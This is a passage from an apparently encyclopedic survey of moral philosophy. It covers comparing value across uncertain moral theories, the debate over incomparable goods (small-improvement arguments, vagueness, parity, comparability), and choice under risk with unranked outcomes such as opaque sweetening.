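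The method requires every theory that values both goods to have the same exchange rate between them. Suppose someone scores futures by welfare plus *k* times knowledge and gives equal credence to two theories, one with a *k* of 1/10 and the other with a *k* of 10. She could hold the value of a point of welfare constant across the theories, or she could divide each theory's scores by its *k* to hold the value of a point of knowledge constant.

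| What has the same value on both theories | Average score of Future A | Average score of Future B |
|---|---|---|
| A point of welfare | 191 | 474 |
| A point of knowledge | 474.5 | 433.5 |

She should choose B on the first approach and A on the second, although her credences and each theory's ranking of the options are the same in both cases.

Tarsney hopes that the reasons behind a theory will settle such cases. His example is Simone, who is unsure whether to accept classical utilitarianism or a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing. If the extra weight reflects an additional evil in deprivation, gains to people above the threshold are worth the same on both theories, and gains to people below it are worth twice as much on the second. If the reason is instead that well-off people have a weaker claim on others' concern, their interests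 count for less on the second theory, and those of the badly off count the same on both. If the theory offers no reason, Tarsney suggests that a gain to the badly off is worth between one and two times as much as on utilitarianism. That range is enough to decide some of Simone's choices.

Theories can also share a procedure instead of a good. David believes that an absolute prohibition rules out any act that he thinks would more likely than not violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but Thomas may be an innocent threat, and David is unsure whether killing innocent threats is wrong. Suppose his credence is 0.7 that Thomas is innocent and 0.6 that killing innocent threats is wrong. If the two questions are independent, the chance that he would violate a prohibition is 0.42, so he may kill Thomas without having to decide how bad a violation would be.

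Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in these ways a comparability class, and concedes that such classes may be "few, small, and far between". He thinks they are still enough to refute a blanket rejection of comparisons. In the same way, someone who cannot compare duties to family with duties to country still compares investments.

Riedener doubts that common content explains even Clara's case. If pleasure is in fact the only good, her comparison concerns how valuable pleasure would have been if beauty had been valuable too, and he finds it hard to believe that there are such facts. Tarsney has replied elsewhere that ordinary reasoning about risk needs a similar assumption. When we don't know whether a button will save five people or kill ten, we assume that the value of pleasure is the same either way. Riedener answers that this is easy to explain if a pleasure's value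 depends only on its intensity and duration. That explanation doesn't cover what pleasure would be worth on a different theory of value.

### A universal scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject Nissan-Rozen's assumption that a theory's ranking of gambles is all there is to value on that theory. They hold that differences in choiceworthiness have sizes on a universal scale, so two theories can rank every option and every gamble in the same way while much more is at stake on one than on the other. Similarly, doubling every length would be different from halving the unit of measurement, even though the ratios between lengths would be the same in both cases.

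Someone certain of one theory would make the same choices as someone certain of the other, so the difference matters only to a person who also has credence in a rival. In Baker's example of the lie that avoids an awkward moment, the right choice depends on whether the Kantian scaling factor is above or below 1/55. On a universal scale, each factor corresponds to a different version of Kantian ethics, and a person can have more credence in some versions than others.

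One way to explain the scale is through emotions. Jacob Ross suggested that theories can differ in how much disappointment a bad choice warrants. Riedener illustrates this with two versions of hedonism. On the "Keyed Up" version, someone who causes a hangnail ought to be extremely disappointed, and on the "Calmed Down" version, someone who causes mass torture ought to be only mildly disenchanted. Both versions give the attitudes the same relative strengths. Riedener finds it implausible that a person with the stronger attitudes is making a mistake about value that a person with the weaker ones avoids, since the first person just seems more emotional.

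If the scale doesn't depend on emotions, as a defender could say, it is harder to know which version of a theory to believe. Every version fits the same judgements about which acts and gambles are better, so those judgements can't be evidence for one version over another. The only relevant evidence would be judgements about what to do when unsure between theories, which are Riedener's starting point.

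### Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people

Harsanyi's conditions on individual and overall good imply that overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Riedener proves a parallel theorem in which theories of value replace people, and m-value (short for meta-value) replaces overall good. An option's m-value is how good it is given a person's uncertainty about both the facts and the correct theory. In his example, Raphael has one pill, which can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. Helping Martha is better on a speciesist theory, and helping Baldwin is better on a non-speciesist one. Raphael wants to know which option is m-better.

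One of the theorem's three premises is that each theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Riedener accepts that some theories violate these axioms, for instance by giving extra weight to avoiding risk, and that people should have some credence in such theories. He therefore treats the premise as a limit on what the theorem covers.

Another premise is that the m-value ranking satisfies the same axioms. This rules out some kinds of caution about moral risk. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories that share a unit. Option X is worth 0 on the first and 31 on the second, while option Y is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. Tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the second. If she scores each option by averaging the square roots of its expected values on the two theories, the coin toss scores about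 3.9, X about 2.8 and Y about 2.7, so by this rule she should toss the coin. But X is m-better than Y, so the independence axiom implies that X is also m-better than the coin toss.

The last premise is a Pareto condition. If two options are equally good on every theory to which a person gives some credence, they are equally m-good. If one option is at least as good as another on every such theory, and better on at least one, it is m-better.

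Harsanyi's corresponding premise about people is controversial. In an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, we can give Antonio and Leonore 20 units of good each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The coin toss gives each person an expected 20.5 units, so Harsanyi's premise favours it. An egalitarian may prefer the equal outcome because, whichever way the coin lands, one person will be much worse off than the other.

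Riedener finds no similar objection when theories replace people, so on this point the theorem about theories has a firmer basis than the one about people. Someone might prefer the option worth 20 on both theories because she is averse to risk in the value of outcomes. But if she were certain of one theory, the same aversion could make a sure outcome worth 20 m-better than an even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 31, even though that theory ranks the gamble higher.

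Given the three premises, a person with fixed credences must rank options by their expected choiceworthiness, Σ *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ*C*ᵢ(*x*), where *C*ᵢ is the value function of theory *i*. The premises require every scaling factor *k*ᵢ to be positive, but they do not determine its size. Suppose Raphael has a credence of 0.8 in the speciesist theory, and we measure each theory's values in units of the gap it assigns between helping Martha and helping Baldwin. Either ranking of the two options then satisfies every premise. Helping Martha is m-better if the non-speciesist theory's factor is less than four times the speciesist theory's, and helping Baldwin is m-better if it is more than four times.

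Riedener closes this gap with a definition. If helping either of them would be equally m-good, then by his definition the difference on the non-speciesist theory is four times as large as the difference on the speciesist one. This gives comparisons between theories a meaning by reducing them to claims about which options are better for someone who is uncertain.

Andrew Sepielli objected that such a definition assumes that people should maximise expected value, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Riedener replies that the premises establish almost all of that conclusion, and that the definition adds only that a theory has no constant extra weight beyond its credence and its stakes. William MacAskill objected in earlier work that the definition reverses the order of explanation, since it seems better to help Baldwin because more is at stake for him. Riedener answers that the definition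 allows an explanation of why one option is m-better, as long as that explanation doesn't appeal to a prior comparison of stakes.

### Where the weights come from

Riedener first argues that some comparisons between theories must be true. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence that all welfare matters and 1 per cent credence that only human welfare does. In one outcome, a million mammals live long and happy lives and one person suffers a hangnail. In another, the mammals live in agony and the person is spared the hangnail. If the theories were wholly incomparable, neither outcome would be m-better. Riedener thinks the first is obviously m-better, which, given his other assumptions, implies that the theories are comparable to some extent.

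A sceptic who always follows the theory she finds more credible can agree about this case without comparing value across the theories. But if she became 51 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, she would have to let the mammals suffer to spare a person a hangnail.

Riedener uses norms for forming beliefs to explain which comparisons are true. People should prefer simpler sets of beliefs, avoid changing their minds more than the evidence requires, and hold beliefs that support one another. Someone who has always been a hedonist and now suspects that beauty is valuable too has no reason to think she was wrong about pleasure, so she should give pleasure the same value on both theories. On this view, a form of constructivism, a comparison is true because someone who followed the norms would arrive at it, not because it matches an independent fact about how theories compare.

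This also suggests how people could know such comparisons, but the answers may differ from person to person. Suppose two people each believed for years that *k* was 1/10, and now have equal credence in 1/10 and 10. One thinks that if she was wrong, she never appreciated learning, so she has reason to keep the value of welfare constant and choose Future B. The other thinks that if he was wrong, he overrated comfort, so he has reason to keep the value of knowledge constant and choose Future A.

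Riedener accepts that comparisons can vary in this way. He says people with different histories may reasonably believe different versions of the same theories. A critic could object that the two people agree about the futures and the probability of each value of *k*, and that their explanations for their own past mistakes seem a poor reason to choose differently.

Riedener considers completeness the least plausible of the axioms. Some theories leave certain outcomes unranked, and even two complete theories may be only roughly comparable. He doubts, for example, that any exact number of hangnails is as bad on a hedonistic theory as a broken promise is on a theory about duties. *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener 2015) extends the theorem to theories that are not precisely comparable, as does the later book. Without completeness, the m-value ranking is represented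 by a set of functions (a multi-utility representation) instead of a single function.

Suppose the gap between helping Baldwin and helping Martha is between two and six times as large on the non-speciesist theory as on the speciesist one. If Raphael's credence in the non-speciesist theory is below 1/7, helping Martha is m-better. If it is above 1/3, helping Baldwin is m-better. His actual credence of 0.2 is in between, so neither option is m-better.

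### Taking expectations without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that people could avoid comparing theories by not assigning credences to theories at all. Instead, a person divides her credence among hypotheses about the values that the correct moral theory's utility function, whatever it is, gives to her options. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Because every hypothesis is about the same function, there seem to be no separate scales to compare.

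The proposal suits people who have moral doubts but no complete theories, and it concerns only the options they face. But the moral utility function still has no natural unit. Someone can be unsure whether a room is at 20 or 25 degrees Celsius because the freezing and boiling points of water fix the size of a degree. To say that a future might have a moral utility of 78 or 870, they also need something to fix the size of a unit.

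We can treat "*k* is 1/10" and "*k* is 10" as hypotheses about the one correct function. Future B has the higher expected value if a point of welfare fixes the unit, and Future A does if a point of knowledge fixes it. Referring to a single function doesn't tell us which unit to use, so under Carr's proposal we have the same problem comparing hypotheses that we had comparing theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, also argues that the need to justify comparisons is not limited to comparisons between theories, so Carr's method doesn't avoid it. Aboodi still thinks people can put the method into practice.

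### Methods that need no shared unit

My Favourite Theory uses only the most credible theory's ranking of options. It ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories, and its result can depend on how finely we divide theories. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a single Kantian theory. If she divides her credence in utilitarianism evenly among ten slightly different versions, each has only 6 per cent, and the rule selects the Kantian theory. Gustafsson and Torpman's defence of the rule treated two theories as distinct unless the person was certain that they would never recommend different acts, which makes such divisions hard to avoid.

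The rule also violates the Pareto condition, because it ranks two options equally whenever they are equally good on the favourite theory, even if one is better on another theory. A supporter could use the other theories to break ties, but the slightest advantage on the favourite theory would still outweigh any loss on the rest. Riedener's theorem implies that every repair of this kind fails, because for theories within its scope, any m-value ranking that satisfies both the Pareto condition and the axioms is a weighted sum.

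Tarsney suggests a compromise for someone who thinks utilitarian and deontological theories can't be compared. They could compare consequentialist theories with one another and deontological theories with one another, then follow the group in which they have more credence. Their choice would then depend much less on how finely we divide theories, but it would still ignore the stakes according to every theory in the other group.

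The kind of bargaining that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose takes every theory into account without a shared unit, but each theory must have its own interval scale. Including theories that only rank options therefore requires a further rule.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, from the Happier Lives Institute, defends dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to one's credence in each. Someone with £1,000 and a credence of 0.7 in one theory would spend £700 as that theory recommends and £300 as the others recommend. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would often require her to spend all of it on whichever cause does the most expected good per pound. Proportional division ensures that less credible theories get a share but, like bargaining, ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

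The institute's paper extends the approach to choices between discrete options, where proportional division is harder to interpret. Raphael cannot split his pill, but he could hold a lottery that gave Martha an 80 per cent chance and Baldwin a 20 per cent chance, matching his credences. However, if he accepts the independence axiom, the lottery cannot be m-better than both of the options it might select.

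## Goods that may have no common measure or ranking

Even someone certain of one moral theory may be unable to rank two futures if the theory values both welfare and knowledge. Philosophers often call such goods incommensurable, but they use the word for at least four different claims, only some of which rule out a scalar utility.

### Four claims

One claim is that two goods have no common unit. Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, reserves the word "incommensurable" for this claim. She notes that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. The lack of a common unit doesn't rule out a scalar utility, because an ordinal function needs no unit. A ranking of gambles that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms yields an interval scale for overall value even if welfare and knowledge have no common unit.

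Another claim is that two goods have no general rate of exchange. David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations in which people compare them. If this is true of welfare and knowledge, no fixed value of *k* is correct, but a function can still combine them without one. Suppose overall value is welfare multiplied by knowledge, so that Future A scores 1,800 and Future B scores 5,600. One more point of knowledge is then worth 4.5 points of welfare in Future A but less than one in Future B.

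Henry Richardson distinguishes two views about such conflicts. On "strong commensurability", which Donald Regan defends, a single common value settles how goods rank in every conflict between them. On "weak commensurability", some value settles each conflict, but it may be a different value each time. Weak commensurability can produce rankings that no function represents. Suppose Future C has welfare 80 and knowledge 50, and welfare settles each comparison unless the two futures differ by more than 50 points of knowledge, in which case knowledge settles it. A is then better than C, and C is better than B, because each has more welfare. But B is better than A, because it has 60 more points of knowledge, so the rule ranks every pair but the rankings form a cycle.

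A stronger claim is that some particular outcomes are incomparable, meaning that no ranking of them is true. Wiggins calls conflicts between such outcomes "circumstantially cum tragically incommensurable", though Richardson doesn't think that all of them are tragic. If two outcomes are incomparable, the betterness ranking is incomplete, so no single numerical function can represent it exactly.

Joseph Raz claims that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because the judgement that companionship and money are incommensurable has a symbolic meaning. He denies that companionship is worth more than money, because if it were, anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks such a person has chosen a kind of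 life that may be fulfilling in other ways but leaves no room for companionship.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that this makes incommensurability relative to the social conventions a person takes part in. People may also refuse to trade goods that can still be ranked. For example, a function could rank whole futures partly by how much friendship they contain, even if the people in those futures would never put a price on a friend. Raz's claim rules out a scalar utility only if the comparisons people rightly refuse to make are never true.

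Elizabeth Anderson argues that a comparison has no truth value if making it serves no practical purpose. She says that ranking all works of art by their intrinsic aesthetic value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". She also thinks that someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should consider what she owes her mother and her friend, without comparing their overall value. Chang replies that people sometimes need the comparisons that Anderson thinks they have no reason to make. Someone who had to choose between Futures A and B would have an obvious reason to compare them.

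### The small-improvement argument

Most of the debate about incomparability concerns an argument that Raz made famous. Someone could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and would succeed as either. Neither career seems better, yet they don't seem equally good, because a slightly better legal career still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. Ronald de Sousa had made a similar argument about preferences in 1974, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce credited an earlier version to Howard Raiffa.

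We can apply the argument to A, B and Future A+, which has one more point of welfare than A:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A and B are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better than the other.

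The second premise follows from the principle that a gain on one dimension, with no loss on any other, makes a thing better overall. Hedden and Muñoz call this principle Strong Pareto in *Dimensions of Value* and defend it against counterexamples such as Chang's unbalanced life. The other two premises depend on a judgement about how different A and B are. If the futures were almost identical and nearly equal in value, one point of welfare would determine which was better. But A has much more welfare and B much more knowledge, so it is hard to see how one point could do so.

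A more direct argument is that nothing favours one way of weighing welfare against knowledge over all the others, so no comparison that depends on the weights is true. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) find arguments of this kind in Derek Parfit, Amartya Sen and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes applied the argument to confidence, imagining three sets of experiments that each support a different generalisation. The first set has the most experiments, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports the generalisation with the widest scope. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation was most probable. It is harder to deny directly that such items are equal than to deny that one is better, and the small-improvement argument adds a separate reason for denying that they are equal.

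Anyone who ranks the futures with a single function must reject one of the premises. If overall value is welfare plus *k* times knowledge, the first premise is false unless *k* is exactly one third. If *k* is one third, A+ is better than B, so the third premise is false. A defender of the function therefore needs to explain why all three premises seem true.

### Ignorance

One explanation is that the futures have a ranking we don't know. Regan holds that if two things are specified well enough for it to make sense to ask about their intrinsic value, either one is better or they are precisely equal. Comparisons that involve several considerations are complex, so it would not be surprising if people often got them wrong.

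This explanation seems natural for careers, since nobody knows exactly how a career will turn out. It is less natural for A and B, because we have stipulated their welfare and knowledge, so we can only be ignorant of how much knowledge matters. Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Someone who disagrees has to accept that *k* has an exact value, and it is hard to say what would make it 0.34 rather than 0.33.

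### Vagueness

Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Some people are clearly bald, others clearly not, and some are borderline. Counting a borderline person's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald, because the meaning of "bald" doesn't specify an exact number. Similarly, the meaning of "better" might not determine exactly how much weight knowledge has. "Taller" seems to have no borderline cases, but it concerns a single dimension and needs no weights.

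Broome argues that if "better" is vague, nothing is incomparable. Suppose we compare Future B with a series of futures that all have knowledge 20, arranged in order of welfare. Those with welfare above 94 are clearly better than B and those with welfare below 85 are clearly worse, as they would be if *k* lay somewhere between 1/4 and 2/5. Between them is a zone of futures, including A and A+, that seem neither better nor worse than B. If these futures are incomparable with B, it is false that they are better than B and false that B is better than them. If "better" is vague, both statements are neither true nor false.

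Broome uses his "collapsing principle" to argue that the zone can't contain both incomparable and vague cases. It holds that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose the futures in the middle of the zone are incomparable with B, and the zone's upper edge is blurred. For some future near that edge, it is false that B is better, but neither true nor false that this future is better than B. The principle then implies that it is true that this future is better, which contradicts the supposition. So if any of these futures were incomparable with B, the zone would need sharp edges. Since "better" is vague, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

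Many have criticized the collapsing principle, including Carlson in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Dorr and colleagues accept Broome's conclusion but reject his principle because of this case. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet determinate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both conclusions could be true only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and part did not, which is not the case.

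A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need incomparability as well. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also favour vagueness, using a model in which a word like "better" has several candidate ways of combining its dimensions.

Chang objects that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. An arbitrary decision can settle whether a borderline man counts as bald. But a disagreement about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo is substantive, and no arbitrary decision would resolve it.

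Dorr and colleagues reply with a long series of careers that alternates between two kinds and gradually improves. At each step, someone who believes in incomparability will be inclined to say that neither neighbouring career is better, and to deny that one is good and the other isn't. But if all the denials about goodness were true, the last career could be good only if the first was. This pattern is typical of vagueness, and these denials feel no different from the judgments that neither career is better. The reply shows that a sense of substance isn't a reliable sign that vagueness is absent, though it doesn't show that every hard comparison is vague.

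### Parity and incomparability

Chang argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) that any two valuable things can be compared. She thinks the small-improvement argument shows only that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways things can compare. In her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, which means they are comparable even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. This matters to her partly because she thinks a justified choice depends on a comparison. If the judge of a piano competition could not compare two pianists' musical talent, she could not justify giving either of them the prize for it.

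Chang's main argument for comparability, the chaining argument, also applies to the two futures. A future with welfare 60 and knowledge 20 is worse than B on both dimensions, so it is comparable with B. We can turn it into A by adding welfare one point at a time. According to Chang, when two things are very different, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". If so, every future in the series, including A, is comparable with B. If the small-improvement argument has already ruled out the three standard relations, A and B must stand in a fourth.

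Critics have asked whether this is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. Chang also has to accept that a small difference can matter elsewhere in the series. The future with welfare 60 is worse than B, while A is on a par with B, so somewhere between that future and A, a small gain in welfare ends B's superiority. She could say that this is a change from one kind of comparability to another, which is less drastic than losing comparability altogether. But she would still need a reason to think that small gains can cause the first change and not the second.

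Other philosophers doubt that parity is a new relation. Griffin and Parfit described some items as "roughly equal". In Parfit's example, a novelist and a poet are roughly equal candidates for a literary prize, and a slightly better poet need not be better than the novelist. Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that values can be "clumpy", sorting things into groups whose members all count as equally good. Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* defines parity using only the relation "better than".

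In *Value Relations*, Wlodek Rabinowicz instead explains parity through preferences, developing Joshua Gert's idea that value comparisons are judgements about which preferences are required and which are permitted. A is better than B if everyone ought to prefer A. The two are on a par if we may prefer A and may also prefer B. This makes parity easier to understand, but Dorr and colleagues object to what the account implies about "at least as good". Suppose we must either prefer A to B or be indifferent between them, and either is permitted. On this account, A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, yet A isn't better. They think the meaning of "better" rules this out.

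If the chaining argument and the other explanations all fail, A and B may be incomparable. But the difference between welfare and knowledge would not be enough to explain why. Chang compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Music and painting are as different here as when we compare Mozart with Michelangelo, but Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi. The fact that each option is better in one respect is not enough either. A future with welfare 89 and knowledge 95 has slightly less welfare than A, but few people who value both goods would hesitate to rank it higher. A believer in incomparability must explain why ranking fails only when the options are more closely matched.

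*Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers cases in which even a huge improvement doesn't settle the comparison. If raising A's welfare from 90 to 100 still didn't make A better than B, the zone of unclear cases would be wide. That alone would not rule out vagueness, because Broome holds that a vague zone can also be wide and important.

### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that incomparability conflicts with the logic of comparative words. They defend a principle called Comparability, which applies to every word for a quality that comes in degrees, such as "good", "healthy" or "funny". For "good", the principle is that if *x* and *y* are each at least as good as themselves, then *x* is at least as good as *y* or *y* is at least as good as *x*. The condition excludes cases where the word doesn't apply. For example, the square root of two has no height,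 so it need not be taller than, shorter than or as tall as the Eiffel Tower.

Their first argument is that Comparability explains inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If Taylor's is no better than Kyle's, then Kyle's is at least as good. If the two papers could be incomparable, either inference could have a true premise and a false conclusion. People don't make such inferences with relations that plainly leave some pairs unrelated. For example, nobody concludes that your computer is part of my carburettor from the fact that my carburettor isn't part of your computer.

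An opponent could reply that comparative sentences presuppose that the items are comparable, so the inferences work whenever such sentences are appropriate. Dorr and his co-authors test this reply with sentences containing "might". "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" still presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari, so "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" should still presuppose that the papers are comparable. But it would be bizarre to object to that sentence because the papers might not be comparable. The reply would also make the small-improvement argument very odd, because its premises would presuppose that its conclusion was false.

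Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Similarly, any good future is better than any future that isn't good. The judgements behind the small-improvement argument seem equally plausible wherever the line between good futures and the rest falls, so suppose A+ is good and A isn't. If B is good, it is better than A, and if B isn't good, A+ is better than B, so B can't be incomparable with both.

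Insisting that incomparable futures always lie on the same side of the line would eliminate incomparability if there were enough such lines. The same inference seems valid for "very good" and "one of the best", and people can draw those lines in many different places. Nothing on one side of any of these lines could then be incomparable with anything on the other.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Johan Gustafsson had already rejected the principle for "good", because given other assumptions about value it conflicts with incomparability. Rejecting it is at least consistent. Suppose that *k* can take any value from 1/4 to 2/5, and that a future is good if it scores at least as high as A+ on all of these values. A+ is then good. B is not, because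 it scores 90 to A+'s 96 when *k* is 1/4. But A+ isn't better than B, because B scores 102 to A+'s 99 when *k* is 2/5. On this account, B can fail to be good without being worse than a future that is good.

Dorr and colleagues find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good. They ask why anyone who dismisses this inference should trust the similar appearances that support transitivity. This is a difficult question for defenders of the small-improvement argument, which relies on transitivity. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels think that "better" violates transitivity, but most people who believe in incomparability disagree.

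Even if English comparatives obey Comparability, philosophers can define relations that don't. Logicians sometimes say that one proposition is "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and in many pairs neither proposition entails the other. Dorr and his co-authors don't count this as a genuine comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from combining "strong" with the ordinary meaning of "as". They say something similar about phrases such as "at least as edifying and entertaining". Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. A theorist could likewise use a relation such as "scores at least as high on every reasonable value of *k*", which leaves A and B unranked. Comparability implies only that "at least as good" doesn't mean this.

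Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl accept some surprising further conclusions in *Consequences of comparability* (2021). They think that preferring tea to coffee is the same as liking tea more than coffee, and infer that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. They also conclude that everyone has an exact numerical credence in every proposition in which they have any confidence at all. They acknowledge that critics may treat these conclusions as further reasons to reject Comparability.

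Dorr and colleagues answer the small-improvement argument partly by appealing to vagueness. People sometimes say that a borderline case isn't bald but isn't not bald either, meaning that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. "Neither A nor B is better" may be true only in this weaker sense. If it is vague where *k* lies between 1/4 and 2/5, none of the argument's three premises is definitely false. The first is true when *k* is exactly 1/3, the second is always true, and the third is true when *k* is at least 0.35. But no value of *k* makes all three true. Dorr and colleagues add that writers who use such arguments tend to hedge, as Parfit does when he speaks of "no precise truths" about which of two pains is worse.

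They also suggest that the standard for calling things equal may change during the argument. A hiring committee can reasonably say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would then have put one of them ahead, because we often ignore small differences when we call things equally good. We may first compare A and B by a coarse standard, on which they are equal and A+ is no better than either. When we then ask whether A+ is better than A, we switch to a finer standard and no longer have the same reason to accept the first premise.

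Both explanations depend on classical logic, since Dorr and colleagues assume that a man who is a borderline case of baldness is either bald or not bald. They point out that philosophers who think vagueness creates exceptions to this rule will also doubt Comparability. They suggest that these philosophers consider a conditional version, which says that if A is not at least as good as B, then B is at least as good as A.

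### One function, several or none

If the futures have a ranking we don't know, a single function may be correct even though we can't identify it. We could divide our credence among values of *k*, but averaging the resulting scores would require a common unit, as averaging across rival moral theories does.

If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise gives a complete ranking that its own function can represent. In the example, there is one function for every value of *k* from 1/4 to 2/5. On each function, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. Completeness is therefore true, although it isn't definite which future is at least as good as the other. But if vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, as some philosophers believe, only one of the functions is correct.

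Someone who thinks A and B are on a par or incomparable can use the same set of functions as a multi-utility representation. She would say that completeness is false because the functions rank the two futures differently. So two people can use the same functions and agree about which comparisons are settled, but disagree about whether the ranking is complete.

A multi-utility representation leaves both parity and incomparability as unranked pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them. Rabinowicz's permissible preferences can. If some permissible rankings put A above B and others put B above A, the two are on a par, and a single utility function can represent each ranking if the ranking is complete. If every permissible ranking leaves A and B unranked, they are incomparable, and each ranking needs its own set of functions.

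Even a set of functions cannot represent the circular ranking of A, B and C. If every function puts A above C and C above B, every function also puts A above B, so none can put B above A as the circle requires. There is also no comparison to represent when two things are compared in a respect that doesn't apply to them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the number four and the colour blue cannot be compared in tastiness because neither has a taste.

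## Choosing under risk when some outcomes cannot be ranked

Someone who can't rank Future A against Future B may seem free to choose either. It is harder to say what she should do when each option is a gamble that could lead to either future. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, described the pattern of preferences that makes this difficult, and two plausible principles support different choices for someone who has those preferences.

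### Opaque sweetening

Let B+ be Future B with one more point of welfare, just as A+ is Future A with one more. A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but one point isn't enough to rank either version of A against either version of B. A planner who accepted every value of *k* from 1/4 to 2/5, for example, would rank the futures this way. Suppose she must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

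| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Philosophers call this case opaque sweetening because the planner knows that the sweetened gamble contains an improvement but doesn't know which future will have it.

Under one principle, Stochastic Dominance, the sweetened gamble is better. The principle ranks one gamble above another if its chance of doing at least as well as each possible outcome is never lower, and is sometimes higher. Both gambles give an even chance of something at least as good as A, and an even chance of something at least as good as B, but only the sweetened gamble gives any chance of something as good as A+. A multi-utility representation also ranks the sweetened gamble higher, because it averages 81 + 50*k* and the plain one averages 80 + 50*k*.

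The planner could instead compare the gambles' outcomes for each way the coin might land. The sweetened gamble yields B+ instead of A on heads and A+ instead of B on tails, and its outcome is no better in either case. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind this reasoning Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, if a gamble's outcome is not preferred in any state, it is permissible not to prefer the gamble.

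Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a principle of this kind. She objects that people who insist on the sweetened gamble demand a choice that we already know won't bring about anything better, and accuses them of an "expected-value fetish". Ralf Bader replied in 2018 that Stochastic Dominance is enough to support the sweetened gamble. Stochastic Dominance doesn't use expected values, and risk-averse people can accept it.

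Another argument for Statewise Maximality is that we may defer to what we would prefer if we were fully informed. If the planner knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome. Francis and Gustafsson reply with two gambles, one that yields A+ on heads and A on tails and one that yields the reverse. The planner knows that with full information she would not be indifferent between them, but she should be indifferent now. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who also rejects Statewise Maximality, makes the same point. Anyone who appeals to deference must explain why we may defer to a lack of preference but not to a lack of indifference.

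Schoenfield's appeal to actual value faces a different problem. If a state counts as neutral whenever neither outcome is better, a gamble that is better in one state and neutral in the others should be better overall. Francis and Gustafsson use three equally likely states to show that this leads to a cycle.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
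| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in State 1 and neutral elsewhere, G2 is better than G3 in State 2, and G3 is better than G1 in State 3. But all three gambles give the same chances of the same futures. Schoenfield could answer that her principle only permits a lack of preference, so it doesn't require anyone to prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. She would then need a reason for this weaker principle that doesn't support the stronger one equally well.

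Francis and Gustafsson think we should count the considerations in favour of each outcome, even when they don't settle which outcome is better. Knowledge favours the plain gamble by 60 points on tails and the sweetened gamble by 60 points on heads, so these differences cancel out. Welfare favours the plain gamble by 19 points on heads but the sweetened gamble by 21 points on tails, so the considerations together favour the sweetened gamble.

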